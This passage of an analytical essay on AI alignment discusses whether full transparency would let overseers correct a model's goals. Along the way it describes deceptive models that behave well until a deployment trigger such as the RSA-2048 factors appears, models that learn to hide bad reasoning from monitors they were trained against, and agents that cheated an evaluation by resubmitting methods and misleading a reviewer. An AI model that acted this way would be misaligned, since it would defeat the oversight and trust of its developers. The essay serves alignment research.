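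The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in training and in use. A model that aims to keep its own goal has a reason to behave well in training, since bad behaviour would lead the algorithm to change it. It would look for signs that training is over, such as a later date. Christiano suggested another possible sign, the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring competition. A model could behave well until these factors appear in its input. Its overseers could not produce them to test it, but somebody may well publish them one day, and the model could check them with a single multiplication.

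### Describing a situation instead of creating it

Christiano thinks overseers would need to know what the AI knows even if they trained it only to copy good examples. Copying a trustworthy demonstrator is a sound objective, so outer alignment would not require an informed overseer. But a network that copies well in training could still have another goal, so the overseer would have to judge what the AI does and also find out under what conditions it would do something else.

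Adversarial training uses knowledge of those conditions to correct the model. Another system, the adversary, looks for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the training algorithm penalises the model for misbehaving. *Latent Adversarial Training* explains that, if the model is deceptive, researchers would like to create inputs that trick it into believing that it is already in use. But if the model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, nobody can create the input. Christiano therefore proposed that the adversary only describe the input, for example as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and that the overseer judge what the model would do if it received one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

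The overseer judges whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, which is a lower standard than good performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Christiano wants the standard to be strong enough that people would be happy with any model that always meets it and does well on average, but he doesn't want it to make a hard task much harder.

In Hubinger's version, the penalty for a model M is

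L_M = P_M(Adv(M)(x) | x ∼ deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ∼ deploy).

x ∼ deploy means x is an input the model receives in actual use. Adv(M) is the adversary's description, and Adv(M)(x) means x fits it. C(M, x) means the model acts unacceptably on x. The left factor is the probability that a real input fits the description, and the right factor is the probability that the model acts unacceptably on an input that fits. An amplified version of the model, such as a person working with many copies of it, estimates both probabilities.

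For example, suppose one input in 100,000 will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer is 90% sure that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. If the adversary had described "a question about the weather", the probability of such an input might be one in 20, but the probability of misbehavior would be tiny, so the penalty would be much smaller. Multiplying by the input's probability also stops the adversary from winning with far-fetched situations. Without it, engineers would have to forbid descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because any model might fail on those.

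If the overseer's estimates are right, the penalty is at most the true probability that the model acts unacceptably on a real input, because it counts only failures that fit the adversary's description. The two are equal when the description covers every failure. A poor adversary's description misses some failures, which makes the model look safer than it is.

In this scheme the model helps oversee itself, so a model with a bad goal could also spoil the inspection. Hubinger suggests having a trusted older version do the inspection, before newer versions become able to deceive it. If something goes wrong during the next thousand versions, the inspector can find the first bad one in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range. Engineers can then retrain from the version before it.

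This gives the overseer a definite way to correct the motives she sees, but she has to see a great deal. She starts out uncertain and passes a model only once she is nearly certain that it will never act unacceptably, so failing a bad model is fairly easy and passing a good one is harder. Hubinger thinks the approach depends most on whether any competitive model is transparent enough to pass. He concludes that the overseer must know more about the model than the model knows about itself.

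Shah's phrase "knows everything the model knows" does not cover that, although his talk of understanding the system completely would. The difference matters for another of Hubinger's hard cases, a model that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer who knew only the model's present thoughts would find no deception, because the model has not yet thought of deceiving anyone.

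### Better evidence and no remedy

In a dialogue with Shah, Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of how AI could help with alignment, and Shah offered three. AI assistants could inspect a network, run experiments on it and give its neurons names that people understand. They could also rewrite the network as readable Python code. Or they could search for inputs on which the network would do something that people would rate as bad, and engineers could then train on those inputs or use them to test other methods.

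Yudkowsky replied that better transparency would leave people "looking at stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", but unable to change those plans. He described a company that scales up a game-playing system until it starts trying to manipulate people. The staff recognise the warning sign and know easy ways to make the manipulation disappear from view, but none that removes its cause. Meanwhile, it gets easier for everyone else to build such a system. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believes and developers had no agreement not to race.

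Shah also pointed out that training on bad inputs does change the system. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, but he saw it as another clever trick with training objectives and labelled data. Such tricks had always been the plan, and he never expected them to be enough. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the changes overseers make to an AI would alter its goal.

This objection is weaker the more the overseer understands. She learns only where to look from the name of a neuron, but she could edit the AI if she had all of it as readable code, though she would still need to find the part that sets the goal. Hubinger considers training networks with separate parts for their picture of the world, their planning and their objective, so that an overseer could check the objective directly. Shah was somewhat sceptical, because he guessed that many kinds of intelligent thought don't divide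 up this way. If a goal is spread across a million lines of code, the overseer might understand every line and still be unable to correct the goal in any one place.

Even an overseer who could edit nothing would have a crude remedy, which is to train another AI and look again. If each training run has a probability q of producing an acceptable goal, then k runs produce at least one with probability

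1 − (1 − q)^k.

For Shah's overseer, who can see every goal, much depends on how rare acceptable goals are among trained systems. Let q be the chance that a training run produces an AI with acceptable goals. If q is 5%, 60 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one such AI. If q is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.006%. Discarding AIs until one has acceptable goals is a form of rejection sampling, and it works only if the overseer makes almost no mistakes. She must also finish inspecting each AI before it acts, because Yudkowsky expects the first output of a superintelligent system to kill everyone who could have labelled it as bad.

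### Whether good generalisation assumes the answer

Yudkowsky expects them to be extremely rare. Shah asked him why engineers couldn't train an AI on human judgements about a wide range of harmless tasks and hope that it would also behave well on dangerous ones. Shah wasn't confident either way about whether this would be safe. Yudkowsky answered that any task powerful enough to save the world is utterly unlike the harmless ones. Shah replied that difference alone proves little, since nobody would conclude that a robot that learned to drive in blue cars must fail in red ones.

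Yudkowsky accepted this point, adding that humans "generalize from the savannah to the vacuum". He expects, however, that an AI's ability to plan will carry over to dangerous tasks but its corrigibility will not. He uses "corrigibility" to mean the properties that would keep a system from turning on people who had not built it exactly right, such as letting them shut it down.

Soares expected this difference because almost every task rewards the kind of thinking that leads to success in general, so training constantly teaches it. He argued that the tasks don't contain the values people want an AI to have, and that those values are known to lack a simple boundary. Shah disagreed about the values, arguing that models learn by predicting internet text, which contains a lot of information about what people value, and that training on human feedback is also fairly closely tied to values.

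The pessimists had a further argument from MIRI's own research. MIRI researchers had tried to describe an AI that pursues a goal effectively, lets people shut it down, and doesn't try to bring the shutdown about. Soares said they had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, and they failed. Their failure is evidence that the conflict is fundamental, but as with Shah's inability to tell a story of doom, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

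Shah then asked Soares whether a sufficiently enhanced Soares could produce a plan to help an alien civilisation while staying open to its corrections. Soares answered that he would be capable of helping the aliens but not motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger comes from bad motives rather than from planning ability, and asked why a well-motivated planner should be nearly impossible. Soares thinks the hard part is aiming a powerful planner. He agrees that having a planner that only makes corrigible plans for a given goal would mostly solve the problem, but he thinks optimists who start from such a planner have assumed away the difficulty.

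The charge is unfair because Shah claims only that training is not overwhelmingly likely to give planners the wrong goals, not that it will give them the right ones. He doesn't need to assume that any particular training method works. But he offers little evidence for his claim, and neither man describes a test that would show how often training gets the goal right.

Full information would give the overseer such a test, at least for the systems she has trained. Soares notes that a young, weak AI might accept correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good in its own way, or because it has another goal and calculates that resisting would be riskier. All three behave alike while weak, but an overseer who knew their calculations could tell them apart without having to guess how their motives would carry over. Doing this early would be important, because Soares expects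 only the corrigible AI to keep accepting correction once it is strong.

### Thoughts the AI never has

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that an overseer would find a bad motive. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), he argues that an AI may kill everyone without ever thinking about killing anyone. It might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because oxygen rusts its equipment. He compares this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built things nearby without thinking about the flower. The overseer would have to work out for herself that a very complicated plan will kill people, because the AI has no thought about killing for her to read.

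A commenter called Buck gave a similar example in which people build a house where a colony of ants lives. The ants may resist however they can, and the people can still succeed without once thinking about it. But Buck considered this kind of disaster much less likely than one in which the AI thinks about deceiving people. People will be watching for an AI that tries to gain power, and the most obvious reason they would miss it is that the AI is trying to keep them from noticing.

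Wentworth expects AI to be so far ahead of people that the comparison with ants holds. He imagines a policy dispute in which his opponents are much less able than he is. They manage only a small protest, while he identifies the one or two officials whose agreement he needs and meets with them. He can ignore the protest because those officials will ignore it too.

Shah largely agreed with Buck. He argued that while an AI runs on computers that people oversee and can switch off, many of the easiest plans, such as asking people for more resources, would reveal that it is misaligned. If it rejects these plans because people would switch it off, it is thinking about deceiving them. Its habits may keep such plans from ever occurring to it, but something must have given it those habits, and an overseer who watched the training might notice it. Shah granted that the overseer might not be smart enough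 to do so. He also had more sympathy for Wentworth's argument in the case of an AI already loose on the internet, on computers that nobody oversees.

Another commenter, leogao, sorted the possible disasters by what the AI knows. If the AI intends the deaths, or foresees them and doesn't care, an informed overseer can find out. If it doesn't foresee them, she can't learn about them from what it knows. Some unforeseen deaths would happen even if the AI tried its hardest to prevent harm, and leogao, like Shah, places these mostly outside alignment. Others would result from negligence, because the AI could have worked out what its plan would do to people but didn't.

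Negligence is the hardest case for Shah. It looks like a lack of knowledge, which he treats as a separate problem, but an AI that could easily have foreseen the deaths and never checked also has something wrong with its motives. The overseer has to notice that the AI lacks the concern for people that would have made it check, because there are no hostile thoughts to find. She could probably see this if she understood how the whole system makes decisions, but she might not see it from a list of everything the AI knows.

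Asking the AI a question can also prompt the missing thought. Buck proposed asking it, every five minutes if necessary, whether people will end up powerless if they let it keep running. He thought many misaligned AIs could easily answer this correctly before they became dangerous, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such a question from its own picture of the world. A language model might instead produce the text that usually follows the question on the internet. Somebody using tools to read the network would then confirm that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss would trust a meaningless answer.

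This is the problem of building an honest reporter for the vault, and Wentworth thinks people would use a solution if they had one. Shah assumes the overseer has one. Wentworth's objection then applies only if nobody asks the right question, or if somebody asks it and the AI cannot foresee the harm.

### Training against what the overseer can see

If an overseer penalises bad thoughts, the AI can lower the penalty either by no longer having those thoughts or by having them in a form that she doesn't recognise. Yudkowsky argues that training against the thoughts people can interpret therefore also trains against interpretability. The AI doesn't have to hide anything on purpose, because the training algorithm will keep any change that lowers the penalty.

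Suppose one model in ten has a bad plan, and a monitor detects 95% of such plans and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has a bad plan falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose engineers train all the models against the monitor until it finds nothing, and the models with bad plans keep them in a form it can't read. The probability then stays at 10% when the monitor finds nothing, so its results are no longer informative. Experiments have shown that this can happen. Some reasoning models that researchers trained against a monitor kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

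Deception may be particularly hard to penalise. The forum post *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that deception "is not a simple property of thoughts". If deceiving people would help an AI reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding useful facts may rediscover it even after training has removed every thought labelled as deceptive.

A commenter worried that Hubinger's penalty, too, might produce a model whose faults are harder to detect, because the penalty becomes part of the training objective. Hubinger replied that the overseer's judgements only have to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, training may still fit the quirks of her judgements instead of what she meant, but the model isn't trying to trick her, and he thinks this problem is solvable. He hopes to use the penalty to enforce a condition that is easy to verify and rules out deception.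 His reply is reasonable if the overseer starts watching for deception before it develops and the condition rules it out.

Shah's overseer avoids this problem because she can read every form of thought. Real overseers can't, so the more they use a tool to correct an AI, the less they can rely on it to check whether the correction worked. They can train against some tools and keep others only for checking, but if they repeatedly choose whichever model passes the check, they gradually select for models that evade those tools too.

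### Repairs that researchers have tested

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well repair works once people know what is wrong. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small language models, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
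| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
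| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents saw each other's results before trying again. They could not use benchmark data or have a stronger model write the training examples. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

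On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing the behaviour in only one setting. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average is 40%.

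The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues used that hidden benchmark to choose the final method from the leading ones, so it was no longer an independent check on the winner. They therefore tested the winner with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is consistent with the worry about selecting against a single monitor.

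The repairs were far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. But these results count against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's reply, on which overseers who find bad behaviour can do nothing about it. Most methods built their training examples from the faulty model's own outputs, so the agents didn't need a better-behaved model to copy. Knowledge of the network's internals helped in at least one case, since the methods against jailbreaks combined further training with an edit to the part of the activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests.

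Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change the results.

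The comparison gives the agents an advantage. They could revise their methods after seeing scores, whereas each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

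An overseer who delegates repair to agents in this way also has to oversee those agents. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

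In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The data set behind that result had only about 2,400 examples. The result is encouraging for overseers less capable than the AI they correct, but the gap in capability between these two models is small.

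All of these tests measure behaviour. A model that stops giving in to users may have come to care about the truth, or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of conversation in which agreement is penalised. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that the methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. Yudkowsky could accept every result and still regard the repairs as patches on systems too weak to be dangerous.

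The agents also started with a diagnosis, because other people had built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve against. Shah's overseer would know which goal the AI had learned and where it differed from the intended one, so she could write a test for a failure that nobody had yet seen.

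## Overseers who do not fully know what they want

To repair an AI's goal, the overseer has to compare it with the goal she intends, which she must supply herself. In his first counterexample to Shah's claim, Vaniver imagined that he could tell everything about how an AI was thinking while he remained "a black box to myself". He concluded that he couldn't really tell whether the AI was aligned to him.

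In this counterexample, an overseer may have a definite wish that she cannot see, or she may have no definite wish at all. Vaniver asked whether he wanted the AI to be aligned to his present self or to himself across time, and which side of his inner conflicts it should take, and by what principle. For example, an overseer may want both to finish a novel and to spend her evenings with her children. Better insight into her own mind would reveal a hidden wish, but it might only make a conflict like this one clearer to her.

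### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Psychologists have tested how well people know their own choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

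Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 rounds, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. People did no better when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but participants still caught no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened.

Participants also explained the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some explanations could only have been about the photograph they had been handed, such as praise for a woman's dark hair from someone who had just chosen a blonde. Others still matched the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

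Later experiments mostly found higher detection rates. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 participants caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants caught 40.5% of manipulations, and their detection rate rose from 35% on the first manipulation to 47% on the third. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have found choice blindness in various domains, and that people may come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice.

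People may notice more than they report. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* spoke up about only 10% of the swaps at the time but reported more than half when asked later. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer that showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. Pupils widened in those rounds whether or not the participant mentioned the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them, and they doubt that choice blindness is as general as earlier studies suggested.

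Johansson had considered this explanation, and told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with his participants had ruled out a simple fear of saying that something odd was going on. Both accounts may be partly right, because a wider pupil shows that the participant's brain registered the swap, but not that she was aware of it.

The card trick wouldn't work on Shah's overseer, who knows whether the AI has switched the plan she approved. Her explanations are a bigger worry. If engineers ask her why she approved a plan and build a training objective from her reasons, they may be using reasons she made up on the spot. This worry remains even if Grassi and colleagues are right, because their participants would then have given reasons for choices they knew they had not made. A fair objection is that hardly anybody cares which of two strangers they pick as prettier,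 and an overseer would think harder about a plan for an economy. But making the choice more relevant to the adolescents did not make them measurably better at noticing the switch.

### Behaviour that fits every wish

An AI could ignore what the overseer says about herself and infer her wishes from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this without further assumptions. (This is the same Stuart Armstrong who described siren worlds.)

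They divide a person into a reward R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. They generously assume that the AI already knows the person's behaviour π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation of her fits if

p(R) = π.

The AI is given π and has to find both p and R. This is like trying to find the first of two numbers when all you know is that their product is 12.

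Suppose an overseer eats cake when she is tired and salad when she is rested, and an AI tries to serve her what she really wants.

| What she wants | How well she chooses | What the AI should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Well when rested, badly when tired | Salad |
| Cake | Well when tired, badly when rested | Cake |
| Whatever she does | Always well | Cake when tired, salad when rested |
| The opposite of whatever she does | Always badly | Salad when tired, cake when rested |
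| Nothing in particular | She follows habit | Anything |

Most people would choose the salad explanation, and some would say that she really wants cake and eats salad only when she has the energy to keep up appearances. The other three seem silly, but all five predict her behaviour perfectly, so the AI couldn't eliminate any of them by watching her for longer. The theorem shows that, for any reward, some planner fits the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces her behaviour always fits.

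An AI that guesses a person's reward wrongly can do badly by that person's standards. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result, measured by the person's true reward. Applying an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, however cautious, some reward fits everything it has seen and leaves it with at least half of the greatest possible regret.

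Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation that fits must be enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The three silly explanations are hardly longer than that, because each adds only a phrase such as "and that is what she wants". A sensible explanation of a real person has to add the size of every bias in every situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly explanations. It also can't distinguish the salad explanation from the cake explanation, because reversing both the reward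 and the planner adds almost nothing to the length.

The argument about simplicity is less certain than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only qualitative reasons for thinking that sensible explanations are long, a claim they call a conjecture.

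People infer each other's wishes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. For example, almost everyone assumes that a man who runs after a departing train wanted to catch it. Engineers could build such assumptions into an AI, or it might learn many of them from what people write about one another. But the assumptions differ somewhat between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

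The theorem still applies when an overseer tells the AI what she wants. Speaking is also behaviour, and the AI needs some assumption about when her statements about what she wants are correct.

### When the rating includes the mistake

The scores an overseer gives during training are behaviour too, and they also contain the systematic errors Yudkowsky warned about. One of his examples in the Shah and Yudkowsky dialogue is that people treat losses and gains differently.

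Suppose a factory with 600 workers is in trouble. Raters give the same rescue plan 7 points when the AI writes that it will save 400 jobs, but 4 points when the AI writes that 200 jobs will be lost. An AI that learns to predict the ratings exactly will learn that the wording is worth 3 points, and more data won't correct this because the prediction is accurate. If the AI tries a manipulation and the score rises, the result confirms that manipulation is part of what it is supposed to maximise. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to go further and bypass the raters by taking physical control of the signal that carries their scores.

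Hiring more raters doesn't help much. If individual scores typically scatter by 2 points around their average, the average of n raters will typically be off by

2 / √n.

With 400 raters, this random error shrinks to 0.1 points, but the 3-point gap between the two wordings is as large as before.

Yudkowsky says he was the first to propose, in about 2001, that an AI should learn something other than the process that actually produces the ratings. He says he never found a reliable-looking way to do this.

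Shah's overseer has a defence that ordinary raters lack, because she knows everything the AI knows, including what it has learned about her errors. She can see that it wrote "save 400 jobs" because the other wording would have scored lower, and she can see any plan to seize control of the signal. Full information therefore protects her from every manipulation that she would object to if she knew about it, which covers the worst of Yudkowsky's cases.

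But the map shows only where her ratings differ, not which ratings are mistakes. By the theorem, even perfect prediction of her ratings does not settle whether the plan deserves 7 points or 4. In this case she can easily decide that the wording shouldn't matter, though she must still decide what the plan is worth. In other cases it is hard to say whether there is a mistake at all. Losing a job may be worse for a person than never having had it, and if so, treating losses and gains differently is part of what she values.

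Assistance from other AIs has a similar limit. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, relies on humans judging the smallest questions correctly. Its requirement that arguments be stable might limit the damage from scattered errors, but a bias that affects every subclaim in the same direction could still mislead the judge. An opposing debater who spots the bias could reword a subclaim and show the judge that his answers to the two versions conflict, but the judge would then have to decide which answer to keep.

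### Wishes that the AI can change

In the discussion so far, the overseer's wishes have stayed the same while the AI tried to discover them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what alignment means when those wishes change, and when the AI can help to change them. Current training methods generally treat a person's preferences as fixed.

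In one of their cases, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing. Before he has seen any, Bob values being shown them at −100. Once he believes in them, he values it at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, and doing nothing counts as 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for n rounds is worth

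−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

This is positive from the third round on, so an AI that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert Bob. He will be satisfied with the result, although he would have refused at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table shows what five of them imply for Bob.

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
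|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more rounds ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| That of the Bob somebody has declared to be right | Depends on which Bob they chose |
| That of every Bob he might become, none of whom may end up worse off than if the AI had done nothing | Nothing |

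The first two rules resemble current practice. Some recommender systems add up clicks as they happen, and language models learn from people who rate an answer after reading it. An AI scored afterward gets higher scores by flattering its raters or sounding authoritative.

Counting only the original wish can trap people, even though it seems safer. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that serves only his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

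Making the AI plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution either. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no time to benefit from converting Bob. But it will offer a reader misleading headlines, which get a click now and lose the reader's trust later. An AI that planned further ahead would avoid these headlines.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules have flaws. Some encourage influence that people may not want, while others are so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates his first piano lessons and later loves to play, and most people would be glad that somebody made him practise.

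Shah's overseer would know that the AI meant to change her, and how. Such knowledge would let Bob refuse, but the overseer would still have to decide whether she should. If she relies on her present judgement, she follows the rule of counting only the original wish, and she may turn down changes she would later have been grateful for. If she relies on the judgement of the person she would become, the AI can get approval by turning her into someone who approves. Vaniver's question about his present self and himself across time therefore remains open even when the overseer has all the information.

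Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children whose wishes change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose judgement counts. An AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises even if no rule is best.

### Overseers who disagree

The overseer may also be a group. Carroll and colleagues note that combining one person's wishes over time is similar to combining the wishes of different people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo oversee an AI that can build a hospital, a school or a railway, and all three know everything the AI knows.

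| Overseer | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospital | School | Railway |
| Ben | School | Railway | Hospital |
| Cleo | Railway | Hospital | School |

Two of the three prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the railway, and two prefer the railway to the hospital. Whatever the AI builds, a majority would have preferred something else. If the AI runs two votes, the second between the winner of the first and the remaining plan, it can get any result by choosing the order. To get the hospital, it first puts the school against the railway.

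The overseers would notice if the AI chose the order for this purpose, and they could forbid it. They would then have to choose an order or some other rule themselves, and they could not work out which rule is fair by examining the AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Groups still make decisions all the time by adopting a rule that most members accept.

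One person's inner conflict can have the same structure. If Ann, Ben and Cleo stood for a woman's concerns about her health, her income and her family, the table could describe how she feels about three jobs. This may be why Vaniver asked what principle should resolve his conflicts, as well as which side he should take.

Vaniver also worried about people who are not overseers. He wanted enough coordination that a plan wouldn't leave out large parts of what people now want, and he didn't see how transparency would provide it. A small group that understood its AI perfectly could still carry out a plan that suits only the group.

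### Where alignment ends

Shah answers Vaniver's counterexample by saying that users must settle for themselves what they want. This answer makes most sense if alignment means intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not that is wise. Similarly, if a couple can't agree on how many bedrooms their new house should have, nobody would accuse their architect of working against them. A good architect would ask questions, draw both versions, and wait for the couple to decide before pouring the concrete. An intent-aligned AI should treat an undecided overseer the same way, because she presumably wants it to.

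There are good reasons to separate the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want from the problem of working out what people want. People had trouble knowing what they wanted long before AI existed, and a method that solved the first problem would be a great achievement even if that trouble remained. Separating the two also lets engineers make progress on the first without waiting for philosophers to solve the second.

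The line is harder to defend when the AI changes what the user wants. Bob's wishes depend on what the AI shows him, while the couple's don't depend much on the architect. Whoever trains the AI must choose whose judgement the training objective counts. Engineers make this choice even if they never think about it, as the designers of recommender systems did when they counted clicks. The user can't be left to solve this problem, because the AI may already have influenced her answer by the time she considers it. The problem belongs to outer alignment even on Shah's narrow definition, since it concerns what the training objective rewards.

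Wei Dai, who writes about alignment on the same forum, objects to the line for another reason. He argues that people have safety problems too. Their values developed in a narrow range of circumstances and may fail outside it, much as a neural network can fail on inputs unlike its training data. An AI that faithfully does what people want could quickly give them powers and choices that nobody has ever had, and what they want then might be terrible. Other AIs could also deliberately corrupt people's wishes. Dai thinks AI designers should help deal with these problems.

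Shah could accept all of this and reply that it is a different problem, as he did when Vaniver raised theft and cost. But the more of the danger he attributes to the user, the less it means to say that alignment has been solved.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving alignment by its results rather than by what the AI is trying to do. In his view, people will have solved it if they build superintelligent agents, avoid a takeover that flagrantly violates their intentions and interests, and can get the main benefits of superintelligence, some of them from those agents. Intent alignment is not necessary, because agents that people merely control and can put to good use would also count. It isn't obviously sufficient either, because whether a takeover happens depends on more than an AI's motives.

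Carlsmith nevertheless agrees with Shah about the philosophical difficulties. He doubts that an AI has to aim at what its users would want after ideal reflection, which he suspects may not be well defined. In everyday life, hardly anyone knows where other people's values would lead on reflection. People get along by following shared norms and avoiding what the person in front of them would plainly object to.

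Carlsmith thinks an AI that answers questions honestly would provide most of what people need. An overseer could ask the AI whether she would immediately regret a plan if she knew its consequences, or what ten copies of her would conclude after debating the plan for a month. He thinks the answers to all such questions are roughly everything there is to know about her values on reflection. She would then have to choose which of these imaginary versions of herself to listen to.

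Shah's overseer is close to having such an AI, since she knows everything her own AI knows, including whatever it can predict about her. If Carlsmith is right, she already has all the information anybody could give her about what she wants. She still has to make the choice Vaniver was asking about, and more oversight of the AI won't settle it.

### Oversight that includes the overseer

Vaniver conceded that his objection is weaker if the oversight also covers the humans. The overseer could then see most of what is otherwise opaque to her in her own judgments. She would know when she was inventing reasons for a choice she had never made, when a different wording would have changed her score, and when she was approving a plan because she was tired. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would also be less of a problem for her, because it concerns an observer who knows only behaviour. Someone who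 could see how her brain produces the behaviour might find both a craving for cake and a plan to stay healthy, and see how tiredness makes her give in to the craving.

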